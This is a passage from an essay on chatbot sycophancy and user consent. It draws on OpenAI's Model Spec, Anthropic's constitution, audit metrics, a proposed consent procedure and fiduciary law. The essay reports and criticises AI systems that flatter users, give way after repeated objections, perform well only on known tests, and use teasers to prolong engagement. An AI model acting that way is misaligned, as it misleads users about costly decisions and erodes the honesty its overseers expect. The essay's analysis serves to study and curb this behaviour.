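OpenAI has a stricter rule for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel. Every grant of authority to an agent must include a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms again. Dana's permission to book a flight would therefore expire, but her permission for the AI to side with her against her sister would last indefinitely. OpenAI also warns that asking people to confirm trivial things could train them to approve everything automatically, which is a good reason to ask Dana every few months instead of every evening.

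It also matters when the provider asks Dana for consent. Kirk and colleagues found that people's first impressions of a warm chatbot greatly overstated its lasting appeal, so her answer some weeks later is more informative. But months of unbroken praise may shape that answer, so she should confirm it after using the franker version for a while. A provider that wanted a yes would ask her just after the chatbot had comforted her, or count her silence as agreement.

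### Easy exit and notice of changes

Renewals are poor evidence of a free choice when leaving is painful. The Replika user who would pay $120 to avoid losing her companion might renew at $20 a month even if the companionship were worth only $11 a month to her. If she could move her chat history and the companion's settings to a rival, and this halved the amount she would pay to avoid the loss to $60, the same renewal would show that the companionship was worth more than $15 a month. The provider would defeat this measure if the companion begged her to stay during the export.

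Notice gives users time to find an alternative. In 2026 OpenAI gave users 90 days' notice before retiring o3 from ChatGPT, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and about two weeks for GPT-4o, the model that people mourned. OpenAI had reasons to retire GPT-4o quickly, including the lawsuits. But if notice is meant to let attached users prepare, GPT-4o should have had the longest notice period.

A company that promises notice only before it retires a model could still change the model's personality overnight without breaking its promise. In January 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality and announced the change at the same time. Less than three weeks later, it made the same model's tone more "measured and grounded". Someone who confides in ChatGPT every night may be more likely to notice such changes than someone who uses it for spreadsheets.

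### Separating income from time spent

If a provider gained nothing from a user's consent to flattery, outsiders would have less reason to suspect that it had steered her into agreeing. This would change the evidence about her consent more than it would change the user herself. A flat fee already removes the reward for each extra message, though the provider still needs her to renew. The provider could go further by ignoring return visits when it chooses between versions of a model or sets staff bonuses.

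The Model Spec forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI or to push upgrades. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about a paid plan, and the assistant should point out that the free one may be enough. This is a good rule, but it governs the model's aims, and a company can select for profitable behaviour in a model that doesn't aim at profit. OpenAI's flattering April 2025 update did well in tests partly because people came back to it, regardless of the model's aims.

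OpenAI has also said it intends to optimise answers for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". If the company takes return visits as a sign of benefit, as its spokesperson did when defending them, nearly all time spent in ChatGPT will count as beneficial and the commitment will rule out very little.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI gives up engagement. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, hints of something unsaid kept people talking longest, so the teasers probably increased engagement. They were also annoying, and OpenAI may have reduced them for that reason.

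### Outside audits

An auditor could examine what users can't see: which signals a company rewards in training, how much weight each one gets and which figures decided a release. It could also test the finished model. Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, propose judging chatbots by "contingency", meaning how far their responses vary with what the user does and its likely effect on other people. A contingent chatbot can be warm, but it should respond differently to a real apology and to an excuse. They offer no data and don't settle on a formula, but a simple version would be:

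*C* = P(approval | sound conduct) − P(approval | unsound conduct)

A chatbot that approves of 95% of sound plans and 90% of unsound ones has a *C* of five percentage points, however thoughtful its answers seem. Auditors would need to measure *C* separately for the default version, because Dana has asked for a low *C*.

Companies can train a model to do well on a known test, and a model that is frank in a single exchange may give way after the user objects five times. Auditors would therefore need to test models with new disputes and long conversations. Compton and Nagendran also warn that a system built to be contingent might become too critical, or misjudge people whose culture has a different style of talking. An audit that rewarded disagreement for its own sake would lead companies to build chatbots that users disliked, and users would then choose flattery to avoid the constant disagreement.

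### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules require

OpenAI last updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. According to its release notes, the update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and how they should relate to teenagers, among smaller changes. The main rules on flattery and attachment were in place by October 2025.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic trains its Claude models to have, places more weight on honesty. Claude should "basically never" lie, and shouldn't tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. OpenAI's default also rules out white lies.

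| | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Forbidden unless the user explicitly asks for something else | Claude should avoid it, and should be honest even when the truth is unwelcome |
| Reliance | No relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human ties | Acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection |
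| Engagement | The model may not pursue revenue or upgrades | Claude should be engaging only as a trusted friend is |

OpenAI's rule on human ties is at the "root" level, so no user or business can override it. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial gives some reason to fear that a year of constant agreement would reduce Dana's wish to see other people. If it did, the rule would forbid the sycophancy that the default lets her request. OpenAI hasn't explained how large an effect would violate the rule.

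Under Anthropic's rules, Claude would probably comfort Dana and listen sympathetically to her about the funeral. It could decline to give an opinion of her sister, but it shouldn't agree that her sister killed their father, or call the second kitchen affordable if the figures showed otherwise.

Of these rules, only Anthropic's include a test of reflective endorsement, and they apply it to reliance. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a piece of code, doesn't want to learn to write it, and would happily endorse depending on Claude. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. But the model has to guess what a person *would* endorse, usually from one conversation, and its maker gains if that person keeps using it.

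Under OpenAI's nearest equivalent, the assistant should briefly mention when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, then respect her decision. It should assume that those goals include learning and truth-seeking. This is closer to asking for her actual endorsement, but contextual hints can override the guideline, and a brief mention gives her little to reflect on.

Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues criticise Anthropic in *Claude's AI Constitution Series* for leaving its ethical terms undefined, and recommend tying them to human rights law. That might help define words like "harm", but human rights law gives little guidance on how much praise a garden design deserves. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* raises a more basic worry, that published rules mean little unless the company commits to keeping the public version complete. OpenAI says its public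 version may omit details but is "fully consistent" with what it intends.

### Rules without measurements

Both companies admit that their models don't always follow the rules, and OpenAI has tested how often its models do. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short test conversations with help from AI models, covering 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a seven-point scale, and an answer passed if its median score was at least six. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

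These figures show progress since GPT-4o, but they don't establish whether ChatGPT flatters people. The test has fewer than three conversations for each part of the rules. Guo and Wolfe report scores by broad section, and the one that covers sycophancy also covers honesty and objectivity. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, and they had not yet added longer conversations, where a model is most likely to stop following the rules. An OpenAI model also graded the other OpenAI models.

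OpenAI reported that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory responses involving emotional reliance by 65% to 80%, according to Search Engine Journal. The figure comes from the company's own evaluations and clinicians' reviews. Outsiders can't work out how many such responses remained without knowing how common they were before the update.

Anthropic's measurements of sycophancy are more informative because they come from real use. It analysed 37,657 conversations in which people sought guidance and found sycophancy in a quarter of those about relationships. It then trained newer models on invented examples of relationship advice. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on that subject, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*. So a company that looks for the problem can reduce it. But an automatic classifier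 can only rate answers. To find out whether people would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on AI, Anthropic would have to ask them, and neither company has published results of that kind.

### A consent procedure for "always take my side"

When Dana types her instruction, the provider could respond like this:

1. The chatbot becomes gentler at once. A kinder tone and support when Dana talks about her feelings need no further check.
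2. It asks what else she means, with separate choices for quarrels and for plans that involve money, health or the law.
3. If she wants agreement on either, she picks one of her past conversations and reads a frank answer beside a flattering one. For a quarrel, she also reads what the other person would have been told. A short notice explains what the company earns from her and what it trains its models to reward.
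4. She uses a frank but equally warm version for two weeks and then chooses. Both buttons are the same size, and no answer means no.
5. Her choice lapses after three months unless she renews it, and she can cancel it at any time by saying so.
6. While the agreement is on, the screen shows it. If she mentions a decision that is expensive or hard to reverse, such as the lease, the chatbot offers a frank assessment once, which she may decline.
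7. The company doesn't train on the approval she gives in this mode, so her clicks don't make the chatbot more flattering for anyone else.

The AI could gush about Gareth's singing straight away, since he isn't going to stake his savings on it. The two weeks and three months are guesses that a trial could improve.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for agreement in their quarrels, and half of them would endorse it on reflection.

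| | Would endorse it | Would not | Share of yeses from endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type the request | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Say yes after two weeks | 450 | 150 | 75% |
| Renew after three months | 405 | 60 | 87% |

At the two-week stage *R* is 3, because 90% of the endorsers and 30% of the others say yes. The renewal adds a further *R* of 2.25. It might add less in practice, since someone who misunderstood the demonstration the first time may misunderstand it again. The procedure also loses 95 people who would have endorsed the flattery, though they can ask again.

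### A lonely user and a provider that wants a yes

Walter, the widower whose village has lost its bus, would pass this procedure easily. He would read the two answers, try the frank version and say he prefers the one that agrees with him. His consent would be good evidence that he understands what he is getting. It wouldn't show what he would choose if his friends were within reach, but no consent procedure could show that, so the provider should accept his answer.

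But Walter's case shows two faults in the design. First, two weeks with a colder companion could hurt him badly, so the trial should remove the agreement and keep the warmth, though that may be hard to build if warmth tends to bring agreement with it. Second, the rule that silence means no could leave him with a companion that seems to have turned against him, as happened to Replika's users, so the company should announce any lapse beforehand and in its own name. If he makes the request at four in the morning after hours of confiding, the longer questions can wait until the next day.

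A provider that wanted a yes would test different wordings and keep the one that got the most agreement. If this raised the two-week figures to 475 of the endorsers and 400 of the others, *R* would fall from 3 to about 1.2, and only 54% of the yeses would come from endorsers. The company could still announce that 87.5% of users had confirmed their choice after careful consideration.

Outsiders can't see who the endorsers are, but they could still detect whether the company's wording inflates consent. An independent body could run the same procedure with neutral wording on a random sample of users. If 60% said yes to the neutral wording and 87.5% to the company's, the company's wording would account for the difference. A very high rate of consent should make an auditor more suspicious, because the wording may have produced it.

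The provider could also avoid the procedure by making the default a little more agreeable with each update, until nobody needed to ask for flattery. Auditors would therefore have to keep measuring the default. A rival with no procedure would attract people who want agreement immediately, so few companies will volunteer to be the first to adopt one.

### Duties of loyalty

Some legal scholars would put the obligation into law. Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that many online companies resemble fiduciaries, people such as doctors and lawyers who must act in a client's interest because the client has to trust them. The companies invite trust and learn a great deal about their users, who can't check how that information is used. Balkin would let the companies make money from this relationship but not use the trust against the user. As an example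 of such misuse, an article he wrote with Jonathan Zittrain describes a map service that sends a driver past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant paid for it.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog went further in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would bar companies from designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. This rule suits flattery better than a duty limited to personal data, since the chatbot could mislead Dana about the lease without misusing anything she had told it.

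Loyalty is hard to apply to Dana's request, because she wants a loyal friend, but a loyal adviser would refuse part of what she asks. Fiduciary law handles this by usually letting a client agree to an arrangement in which her adviser has a conflicting interest, provided the adviser can show that he first told her everything relevant. If the same rule applied to chatbots, the provider would have to prove that Dana's consent was informed, so it would have a reason to adopt something like the procedure above.

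Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Part of their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Directors of a company incorporated in Delaware, as many big American technology firms are, owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders.
2. If the company makes its money by keeping people engaged, what is good for shareholders will often be bad for users.
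3. So directors who also owed loyalty to users would have to fail one group, or read their duty to users so narrowly that it changed little.

A company funded by advertising has been compared to a doctor who treats patients for free and earns his living by letting marketers reach them. A promise of loyalty wouldn't do much for those patients while he was still paid that way.

Balkin replied in 2020 that directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a legal duty to users would limit what they can do for shareholders, as other laws do. That seems right, and it removes the formal contradiction. The practical problem is harder because directors would have to interpret users' "best interests" themselves, probably while seeing data that show return visits rising, whereas an inspector can check compliance with a numerical pollution limit.

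Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This weakens the first premise for them. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue to enforce that balance, so Dana couldn't.

Khan and Pozen also feared that talk of loyalty would distract lawmakers from changing how the companies make money. With flattery, another risk is that people will trust a chatbot more once lawmakers call its maker loyal. A general duty of loyalty would therefore work best alongside specific duties. Dana can check whether her instruction lapsed after three months, while a court might need years to decide whether her provider had been loyal.
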